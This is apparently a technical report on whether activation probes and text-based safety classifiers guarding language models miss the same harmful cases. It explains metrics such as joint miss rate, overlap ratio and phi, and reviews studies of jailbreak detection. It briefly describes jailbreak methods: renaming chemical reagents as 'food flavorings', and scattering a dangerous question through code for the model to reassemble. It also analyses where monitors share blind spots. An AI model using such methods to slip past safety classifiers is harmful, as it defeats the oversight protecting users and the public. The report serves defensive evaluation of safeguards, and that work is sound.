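# Do activation probes and output-based safety classifiers miss the same cases?

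## Activation probes, output classifiers and the case for using both

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusals. Developers therefore add detectors, which score each conversation for harm and trigger a block or a closer check when the score is high. A text classifier is a separate model that judges safety from the text alone. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier trained on the numbers that the guarded model computes internally while it processes the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes into public versions of its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Next-generation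 Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system for its Claude models that uses both probes and text classifiers.

Running an activation probe and an output classifier together is a form of defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Even a second detector with good test results adds protection only if it catches cases the first one misses.

### How each detector reaches a score

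A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using the preceding tokens. These lists are the model's activations. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers and uses lists of 8,192 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so it produces about 655,000 numbers per token. The numbers get their meaning through training rather than from a programmer, and they represent whatever helps the model continue the text, which often includes some information about whether a request is harmful.

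The simplest probe, a linear probe, looks for that trace with a weighted sum. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. To find the weights, developers run the guarded model over thousands of labelled examples, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels. This does not change the guarded model. Different probes read different layers. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of the 80 in a Llama model, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional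 Classifiers++*, joined the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.

A probe of this kind can score every token, but the developer needs one verdict for the whole text. Averaging over all tokens works badly on long inputs, because pages of harmless text dilute the scores from one dangerous passage. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead kept a running average that favors the latest tokens and took its highest value.

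A text classifier is usually itself a language model. Developers either fine-tune it (train it further on labelled examples) or prompt it with instructions. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) is an early fine-tuned example, with separate tasks for judging prompts and judging responses. *Granite Guardian* (2024) produces a graded score by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first token of its verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a response classifier with a small added component that scores the text after each new token, so that the system can stop a response before it is complete.

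Activation probes and text classifiers are more alike than their names suggest. A text classifier also has activations, and its final step may be a weighted sum much like a probe's. They differ in which model the activations come from. *PGuard* (2026) uses "native" for detectors that draw on the protected model and "external" for those that run a separate one.

### Prompt, response or whole exchange

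Detectors also differ in how much of the conversation they cover. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the response. Sharma and colleagues used one of each, and attackers exploited the fact that neither read both. In some of the jailbreaks that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, the attacker told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the response looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the instruction. They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which is an output classifier that also reads the conversation leading to the response. A probe that scores response tokens gets this context automatically, because the activations at each token depend on everything before it.

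Several studies cited as evidence about output classifiers tested only prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues state that their detectors use no part of the model's output, and Kramár and colleagues studied only input monitoring. Their comparisons of probes with text classifiers are sound evidence about prompts, but it is unclear how far the results apply to responses, because a harmful prompt often gets a harmless answer.

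In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models about 6,000 prompts. The prompt's label and the response's label agreed on only 50.46% of 41,944 pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from the data, because in two of the four prompt collections "malicious" meant an attempt to override the model's instructions, which isn't necessarily a request for anything harmful. This definition is a less convincing explanation for the differences between models. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

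A detector that receives the response may still rely mostly on the prompt. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained an output classifier on conventional data, then tested it on matched pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe response. It classified 13.9% of the pairs correctly. About 98% of the harmful responses in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well in training from the prompt alone. The researchers had to build a second training set to correct this.

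### Misses, false positives and thresholds

Suppose a developer tests a probe and a text classifier on eight conversations, with the following invented scores.

| Conversation | Truth | Probe | Text classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| B | harmful | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | harmful | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| D | harmful | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| E | harmless | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
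| F | harmless | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| G | harmless | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| H | harmless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The threshold is the score at which a detector flags a case. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags A, B, C and E. Conversation D is a miss, meaning a harmful case that the detector fails to flag, so the probe's miss rate is one in four. E is a false positive, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, is also one in four. The text classifier has the same two rates, but it misses B and wrongly flags G. With its threshold lowered to 0.25, the probe also catches D. On real traffic, a lower threshold usually produces more false positives, so a miss rate means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

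Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The table contains 16 pairs of a harmful and a harmless case. The probe orders all of them correctly except D and E, for an AUROC of 0.94. The text classifier also orders 15 correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still perform very badly at the threshold chosen for it. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes that separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests well did much worse on pairs of requests about the same topic. One of them, at the threshold its developers had set on the broad data, blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a public service can tolerate very few false positives.

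The last column of the table shows an ensemble, in which both detectors score every case and the developer merges their scores or verdicts. With a threshold of 0.5, the average score flags all four harmful conversations and none of the four harmless ones, because the two detectors make mistakes on different cases. If the text classifier had scored D at 0.20, the average would have been 0.25 and the ensemble would have missed D.

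In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute decides which cases a more compute-intensive one checks. Suppose the probe screens every case and passes on those scoring at least 0.25, and the text classifier makes the final decision. The classifier receives A to E, flags A, C and D, and clears E. It no longer receives G, which it wrongly flagged before. But it misses B, which the probe scored at 0.80.

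### Why cost favors probes

A developer who checks every conversation with a second language model pays to run both models. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost if the monitor is about as capable as the guarded model. The smaller classifiers used by Sharma and colleagues still added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. A probe avoids nearly all of this cost because it uses activations that the guarded model already computes in order to answer. The only added computation is the weighted sum.

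Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated the computing requirements for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe is also faster because its score is ready as the model produces each token, whereas a separate classifier runs at least one step behind.

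Cascades also save computation in systems that keep a text classifier. If the first stage uses C₁ of computation, the second uses C₂, and a fraction f of harmless traffic goes on to the second stage, the total is C₁ + f × C₂, leaving out harmful traffic because it is rare. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give illustrative figures of 0.1% of the guarded model's computation for a probe and 25% for a large text classifier. If 5% of harmless traffic reaches the classifier, the cascade uses 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%, of the guarded model's computation.

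Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe, which rules out most companies that rent a model from its developer, and each new model needs a newly trained probe. Large developers still have a strong economic reason to use probes. They would have that reason even if probes missed exactly the same cases as text classifiers, so the popularity of probes is not evidence that they add protection.

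### One percent times one percent

The claim that using both detectors adds protection often rests on multiplying their miss rates. Suppose each detector misses 1% of harmful cases, and the system blocks a case when either one flags it. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one detector doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of harmful cases. Out of 100,000 harmful cases, each detector alone would miss 1,000 and the pair would miss 10. If both detectors miss the same cases, the pair would miss 1,000, as many as either alone. Testing each detector separately can't distinguish these two situations, because each has a 1% miss rate in both. Distinguishing them requires measuring the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that both detectors miss.

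The assumption that failures are independent matters more as safeguards are added. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, and if they are perfectly correlated, once in ten. Dung and Mai mainly had in mind methods for training safe models, but the arithmetic is the same for detectors. They use the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through where the holes line up. Sharma and colleagues use the same model for their own classifiers.

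There are decent reasons to think that a probe and a text classifier miss different cases. One is that they work from different inputs. In one jailbreak that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, the attacker scatters the pieces of a dangerous question through a computer program and asks the model to put them together. The guarded model has to reconstruct the question before it can answer, and the reconstructed question may well show up in its activations. A text classifier has to reconstruct the question itself. It is also a different model, often a smaller one, with its own weaknesses. An early paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reports that the errors of the two kinds of detector are uncorrelated, and Anthropic says that its probe appears to detect things its text classifier cannot, and the reverse. Anthropic's evidence is a score correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors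 rank cases, and the better results from combining them. Neither measures how often both detectors miss the same case. McKenzie and colleagues also got better results from combining the two, but they leave open whether some dangerous states are visible only in the activations.

There are about equally good reasons to expect the two detectors to miss the same cases. Developers tend to train both on the same data, so a type of attack that is absent from the data is new to both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also trained their probe on labels produced by a text classifier, so the probe could learn that classifier's mistakes (ordinary labels worked about equally well, so this is avoidable). Some cases are also hard to classify. Harmful requests about hacking closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems, as Kramár and colleagues note, and the guarded model computes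 its activations from the same words that the text classifier reads. If two requests differ only in who is asking, and the conversation contains no hint of that, neither detector has the information to tell them apart.

A probe may also depend on vocabulary more than its access to a model's internals would suggest. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a method that only counts words and short phrases. The probes were right more than 98% of the time, but the word-counting method was mostly right more than 95% of the time. This could just mean that the test was easy, since the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Wang and colleagues then gave the probes harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, and the probes flagged between 40% and 80% of them. These probes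 were fairly basic and read only prompts, but a probe that reacts to words in this way could easily miss the same politely phrased harmful request that a text classifier misses.

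## How to measure whether two detectors miss the same cases

To find out how often a probe and a text classifier miss the same cases, a developer runs both on the same set of harmful cases and counts the ones that neither flags. Building a fair set with enough cases is the hard part, because good detectors miss few cases and joint misses are even rarer.

### From harmful cases to a table

The developer starts by collecting harmful cases whose labels come from neither detector. Labels from another language model are cheap, but they can hide misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Similarly, if the labelling model and the text classifier both mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, the developer leaves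 the request out of the harmful set and doesn't count the classifier's miss.

Label errors can also create false joint misses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases labeled harmful are actually harmless. Two good detectors will both clear them, and the table will wrongly count 10 joint misses. Automated labels can easily be this noisy. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around small open-weight models and used a language model to grade whether each attack had succeeded. When they sent the grader an identical prompt twice, the two grades differed in 4.7% of pairs. Joint misses are usually few enough for a person to read every one before reporting a number.

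Next, the developer sets both thresholds using harmless cases not used elsewhere in the test. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of these cases exceed. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 805 ordinary instructions, so each threshold depended on about eight prompts. The false-positive rate also didn't hold for other kinds of text. On harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, the share that got no answer rose from 8% with no safeguard to 26% with one of the probes. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless data used to set it.

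Both detectors must then score the same text for every harmful case. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe an alternative in which each safeguard is attacked separately and the lists of harmful requests that got through are compared. This shows which requests are vulnerable, but not whether any single prompt gets past both safeguards, because the attacker writes a different prompt for each. Logs from a cascade are also unsuitable, because the second detector never receives the cases that the first one clears.

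The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a miss. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) applied most of this procedure to a different kind of safeguard, which checks an AI agent's actions before they run. It used 560 harmful actions to compare a set of hand-written rules with four language models acting as judges. One judge answered "review", a request for a human decision, for 47 of the actions. This judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if "review" counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The choice of how to count "review" reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

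### The two-by-two table

Suppose a probe misses 50 of 1,000 harmful cases, a text classifier misses 80, and 20 cases are on both lists.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| Probe misses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The joint miss rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The conditional miss rate is the share of one detector's misses that the other also misses. The classifier misses 8% of all cases but 40% of those the probe missed (20 of 50). The probe misses 5% of all cases and 25% of those the classifier missed. Doctors face the same problem with repeated tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first.

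The bottom half of the table shows how much a developer who already has the probe would gain by adding the classifier. The classifier catches 30 of the probe's 50 misses. It would catch 46 if the two detectors' misses were independent.

The overlap ratio compares the joint miss rate with the rate that independence predicts. If m₁ and m₂ are the separate miss rates,

overlap ratio = joint miss rate / (m₁ × m₂) = 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.08) = 5

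Independence predicts 4 joint misses in 1,000 cases, and the detectors have five times as many.

Many studies report the phi coefficient instead. This is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, where 1 marks a miss:

φ = (joint miss rate − m₁m₂) / √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here phi is 0.016 / 0.059, or 0.27. There are five times as many joint misses as independence predicts, even though many readers would call this correlation weak. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the same formula rearranged to calculate the joint miss rate from phi and the two separate miss rates. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses an equivalent equation for medical tests, in which the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates plus a covariance.

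The separate miss rates also limit the joint miss rate. Two detectors can't jointly miss more cases than the better one misses, so the joint rate is at most the smaller of m₁ and m₂. It is at least m₁ + m₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies them to pairs of language models that vote to accept or reject an item. In the example, the number of joint misses must be between 0 and 50.

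| Joint misses in 1,000 | Share of the probe's misses that the classifier also misses | Overlap ratio | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 0% | 0 | −0.07 |
| 4 (independence) | 8% | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 5 | 0.27 |
| 50 (maximum) | 100% | 12.5 | 0.78 |

In the worked example, phi cannot exceed 0.78, even if the classifier misses everything the probe misses, because phi can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the same patients took a bowel-cancer test twice. Of ten patients with cancer, the first test missed one, and the second missed that patient and one more. The overlap was as large as it could be, but phi was only 0.667. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate ran from about 2% to 40%. Dividing phi by its maximum, as Yang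 does, corrects for unequal miss rates. In the worked example, this gives 0.27 / 0.78, or 0.35.

Phi also shrinks as misses become rarer, even if the overlap ratio stays the same. If two detectors each miss 1% of cases and have an overlap ratio of 5, phi is only 0.04. Yang's data include a pair of judges with a similar problem. One missed 8 of the 560 harmful actions and the other missed 95. They had 5 misses in common, compared with about 1.4 expected if their misses were independent, but phi was only 0.146. Yang had planned to use a phi below 0.30 as a test for independence, provided that pairs of judges known to be dependent failed it. This pair was known to be dependent and passed, so Yang rejected the test.

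Easy cases inflate the overlap ratio. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 harmful cases that both detectors catch. The separate miss rates fall to 2.5% and 4% and the joint rate to 1%, so the overlap ratio doubles to 10, although neither detector has changed. The conditional miss rates stay at 40% and 25%. Publishing all four cells of the table is the best protection against a misleading statistic. Several of the usual measures, including the correlation coefficient, are functions of those four counts (*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, 2026).

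### Why a score correlation cannot replace the table

Some comparisons of two detectors report only how similarly they rank cases. The example below uses ten invented cases to compare one probe with two detectors it could be paired with. Each detector flags any case it scores at 0.5 or higher.

| Case | Truth | Probe | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
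| 2 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 5 | harmful | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Each detector misses one harmful case and has no false positives. The probe and classifier X rank the cases almost identically, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.99. But the probe misses case 5 and X misses case 4, so together they catch every harmful case. The probe and classifier Y have a rank correlation of only 0.64, but both miss case 5. A developer who chose the classifier with the lower correlation would therefore choose Y, which catches no harmful case that the probe misses.

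Rank correlation depends on the order of all ten cases, whereas joint misses depend only on which harmful cases fall below both thresholds. Including harmless cases makes the correlation a worse guide to joint misses, because any two detectors that work will then correlate. If two detectors each rank every harmful case above every harmless one but order the cases within each group in unrelated ways, their rank correlation will be about 0.75 when half the cases are harmful. Leaving out the harmless cases removes this effect, but the correlation can still mislead. On the five harmful cases in the table, it is 0.9 for X and 0 for Y, which favors the wrong partner even more strongly. The score correlations published for jailbreak detectors are therefore weak evidence about joint misses.

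A detector with a perfect AUROC can still miss harmful cases. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service. The service's risk score separated harmful from harmless gambling cases perfectly, but its recommended action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

### Why false positives are no guide to misses

Two detectors can share many misses but few false positives, or the reverse, because misses occur on harmful cases and false positives on harmless ones. For example, a probe that reacts to violent words and a text classifier that reacts to chemical names would wrongly flag different harmless questions but could still miss the same harmful request.

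Researchers who measure both missed cases and false alarms calculate a separate correlation for each. In the bowel-cancer data from Fanshawe and colleagues, the correlation between the two test results was 0.667 among patients with cancer and 0.479 among those without. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models and estimated the correlation of errors separately for good and bad items. For open-weight models from different families, the averages were nearly equal, at about 0.58 and 0.60, but the two values could differ for a given pair of models.

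False positives are easier to study than missed cases, which often leave no output to examine. Partly for this reason, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) concentrated on false positives when it compared language models that search computer logs for signs of an intrusion. On raw logs, the models produced 37 distinct false positives, and only one came from more than one model. This suggests that requiring two models to agree could reduce false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the models overlook the same attacks.

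Computing one statistic over both misses and false alarms can hide even complete overlap in the misses. In the worked example, when joint misses reach their maximum of 50, the classifier misses every harmful case that the probe misses. If we add 100,000 harmless cases to those 1,000 harmful ones, and each detector independently flags 1% of the harmless cases, phi over all 101,000 cases is only about 0.05.

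### How many cases the test needs

Suppose two detectors each miss 1.4% of 7,000 harmful cases, or 98 cases each. If their misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is 7,000 × 0.014 × 0.014, or about 1.4. Finding none would be only weak evidence that each detector covers the other's weaknesses, because independent detectors would produce no joint misses about a quarter of the time.

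Finding no joint misses only sets an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 7,000 cases, that limit is about 0.043%, while independence predicts 0.0196%. The test therefore rules out heavy overlap, but not a joint miss rate twice as high as independence predicts.

The precision of the overlap ratio estimate depends mainly on the number of joint misses. Estimating the ratio to within about 20% takes roughly 100 joint misses. If two detectors each miss 1.4% of harmful cases, and their misses are independent, it would take around 500,000 harmful cases to get that many.

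The worked example gives a more precise estimate because its detectors miss more cases. For 20 joint misses in 1,000 cases, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 95% interval based on the exact binomial distribution, runs from about 12 to 31 joint misses. This puts the overlap ratio between about 3 and 8, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in each detector's own miss rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The approximation is also unreliable in much larger tests if there are only a handful of joint misses.

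Developers can also check for dependence with Fisher's exact test, which holds each detector's total number of misses fixed and calculates the probability of getting at least as many joint misses by chance. In the worked example, 20 joint misses would almost never occur by chance. Seven or more would occur about one time in ten, so a developer who found 7 would not have a significant result, even though 7 is 1.75 times the predicted number.

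Failing to find a significant dependence between two detectors' misses does not show that the misses are independent. In Yang's study, hand-written rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. They shared 7 misses, where independence predicts about 8. Two judges that each missed 10.5% shared 29 misses, where independence predicts about 6, so their misses clearly overlap. Yang also tested whether the rules' misses were close to independent of the judges', using the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. To count as close to independent, a pair needed an odds ratio between one half and two. In the main analysis, the data left too much uncertainty to establish this for any of the four pairs of rules and a judge. Yang therefore concludes only that the study detected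 no dependence between the rules and the judges.

### Design errors that distort the count

The most damaging error is to let the detectors choose the harmful cases. Suppose the developer in the worked example takes the cases from real traffic and asks people to review only the conversations that at least one detector flagged. The reviewers never see the 20 cases that both detectors missed. The developer's table then has 980 harmful cases, with 30 misses by the probe, 60 by the classifier and none by both. Phi is slightly negative, and the two detectors together appear to catch every harmful case, even though they actually share five times as many misses as expected by chance. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. If only patients with at least one positive result get the definitive examination, nobody can count the sick patients that both tests missed.

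A third detector can help find cases that both detectors miss, but it will probably miss some of them too. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) looked for signs of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed conversations that a language-model judge had flagged and the chatbot's safety classifier had not, and they confirmed 80 misses by the classifier. This method can't find conversations that both the judge and the classifier missed, so clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. Six contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. Reviewing a random sample is the right kind of check, but six cases are too few for a strong conclusion. The true failure rate could still be as high as 39%.

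A test set made up of cases that already evaded one detector distorts the comparison in a different way. If attackers developed every jailbreak in the set against the text classifier, the classifier will miss nearly all of them and the probe will look better. The developer can still measure how often the probe misses cases that got past the classifier, but can't calculate a meaningful overlap ratio because the set leaves out attacks the classifier would have caught.

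Tuning on the test set can hide joint misses. A developer who adjusts the thresholds, or the weights for averaging two scores, while looking at the test cases can choose values that happen to catch the hardest ones. Yang's rules missed 6.2% of the harmful actions in the collection used to tune them and 52.9% in a new collection. Part of the gap arose because the new collection covered cloud systems and other areas that the rules didn't target. Across the 129 harmful actions in the tuning collection, the rules had no joint misses with any of the judges, which would have been misleading on its own.

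When two detectors have different false-positive rates, the one with the higher rate seems to complement the other better than it does. In the extreme case, a detector that flags a random 10% of all cases will catch about 10% of any other detector's misses. Its misses will also be independent of the other detector's, with a phi of 0 and an overlap ratio of 1. But it is useless, because it flags harmless cases just as often. Setting both detectors to the same false-positive rate prevents this problem. The developer should also compare the pair with a single detector whose threshold is set to produce as many false positives as the pair does.

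A detector that never flags anything can be just as misleading. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, two safeguards blocked none of 800 adversarial prompts. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer, so outcomes still varied from prompt to prompt. Because neither safeguard did anything, the outcomes were the same for both, and phi between them was 1.000, which could be mistaken for a perfectly shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts, which makes such cases easy to spot.

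Near-copies make a test look larger than it is. Suppose the 1,000 harmful cases consist of 100 jailbreak templates, each filled in with 10 different requests. If the 20 joint misses all come from two templates, the developer has found only two shared weaknesses. A standard formula for grouped data gives the effective number of cases as n / (1 + (k − 1)r), where n is the total number of cases, k is the size of each group, and r measures how alike outcomes within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different groups) to 1 (identical). With groups of 10 and an r of 0.5, the 1,000 cases give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Developers can account for this by resampling whole templates instead of single cases when they calculate a confidence interval. They should also report how many templates the joint misses come from.

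### Error-similarity measures for language models

Researchers who compare whole models have developed their own measures of shared mistakes. The most common starting point is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from agreement, meaning the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong, and adjusts for the agreement that two independent classifiers would reach by chance:

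error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the worked example, the detectors agree on 910 of the 1,000 harmful cases. They both catch 890 and both miss 20. Independent detectors would agree on 87.8% of cases. Error consistency is therefore (0.910 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or 0.26, which is almost the same as phi.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency as the probability that one of two equally accurate classifiers copies the other's result instead of producing its own independently. When misses are rare, even a little copying greatly increases the overlap ratio. If two detectors each miss 1% of harmful cases and one copies a tenth of the other's results, the overlap ratio is about 11, although error consistency is only 0.1. Klein and colleagues also found that error consistency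 is unreliable for very accurate classifiers. If one classifier makes no mistakes, error consistency is 0 regardless of how the other performs. Even with 400 trials, their simulated 95% intervals were about 0.2 wide.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Its measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It defines observed agreement as the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it gives the options. The paper found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Across 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were also more alike. This is a reason for concern that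 detectors built on strong language models may miss the same cases, though multiple-choice questions are very different from jailbreaks.

CAPA adds little for two detectors that either flag a case or don't. If it uses only their verdicts, it is identical to error consistency. If it uses their probabilities, it treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as almost the same, although a threshold of 0.5 makes the first a miss and the second a catch. That is sensible for comparing models in general, but not for counting misses.

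Another popular measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, doesn't work for detectors. Kim and colleagues found a rate of about 60% on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with a third by chance. But two detectors that both miss a harmful case have both answered "harmless", so their rate would always be 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a version that works when there are only two possible verdicts. It divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the worked example, that is 20 out of 110, or 18%.

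Yang proposes a measure designed for layered safeguards. It converts the joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(m₁ × m₂))

Two independent detectors count as 2 layers. The pair in the worked example counts as 1.4, and would count as 1.1 if their misses overlapped completely. When "review" is counted as a miss, Yang's pairs of judges count as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules paired with one judge count as 1.9 to 2.1.

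Low overlap still doesn't guarantee that a second detector is worth having. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that the average correlation between monitors barely predicts how much an ensemble of them gains. A detector can also improve without improving the combined system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no additional actions that any combination of three judges had missed.

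## What was measured on jailbreaks and weapons requests

The claim that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes on jailbreaks rests mainly on a 2024 workshop paper and two later Anthropic studies, which cover requests for help with biological and other weapons. Neither Anthropic study reports how often both detectors missed the same case.

### The 2024 claim of uncorrelated errors

*Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, compared simple probes with text classifiers as monitors for language models. According to its abstract, the probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, false positives and performance on new data, and they resisted attacks better at every level of attacker access. The abstract also reports that "probe error profiles are uncorrelated with text classifier error profiles" and suggests using probes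 and text classifiers together.

The abstract doesn't define an error profile or specify a statistic, dataset or model. If a profile is a list of individual mistakes that mixes misses with false positives, the correlation could be close to zero even though the detectors miss the same harmful requests. If it is a set of error rates for different types of attack, the detectors could have their highest error rates on different types and still miss the same requests within each type. Without knowing which definition applies, a developer can't use the claim to justify multiplying two miss rates.

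The finding about attackers is a reason to add a probe to a text classifier, since a more robust probe should stop some attacks that get past the classifier. But it gives no reason to expect the classifier to catch attacks the probe misses. If a probe misses 20 attacks and a classifier misses the same 20 plus 60 others, the probe is more robust, but adding the classifier to it catches no additional attacks.

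### Prompt detectors for bioweapons requests

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors to recognize prompts that ask for information about biological weapons. Claude models wrote the roughly 70,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, following a written list of permitted and restricted content. The guarded model was the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. Smaller models from the family, fine-tuned on the same prompts, served as text classifiers and used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the guarded model.

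The researchers tried three linear probes. One averaged the activations of all tokens, and another used the highest value of a running average of the token scores. For the third, they added a question to the end of the prompt about whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, and the probe read only the final token. This probe needs more computation, about 3% of the guarded model's, because the guarded model has to process the added question. The researchers also retrained the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier and left the other layers unchanged.

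The running-average probe and the added-question probe performed about equally well, and both ranked between the 2% and 9% text classifiers. The probe that averaged all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier. Retraining one layer worked about as well as the 25% classifier.

The partly retrained models matched some text classifiers on the test attacks but did noticeably worse than those classifiers on data like the training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that building on a larger model helped these models with unfamiliar examples. If they are right, detectors that reuse a large model's activations may well catch some new attacks that small text classifiers miss. But that advantage would come from the model's size, so a large text classifier might have it too.

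### Why the cascade result is about false positives

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then built cascades that used a fine-tuned version of the largest model as the second-stage classifier. At some settings, the cascade slightly outperformed the large classifier alone, even though a weaker detector selected which inputs reached the large classifier. The researchers think this happened because the two stages made uncorrelated errors.

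The first stage of this cascade can clear prompts but can't flag them, so if the large classifier keeps the same threshold, the cascade can't catch any harmful prompt that the large classifier would miss on its own. It can improve on the large classifier only by removing false positives. The following numbers are invented.

| | Misses in 1,000 harmful prompts | False positives in 10,000 harmless prompts |
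|---|---|---|
| Large classifier alone | 50 | 100 |
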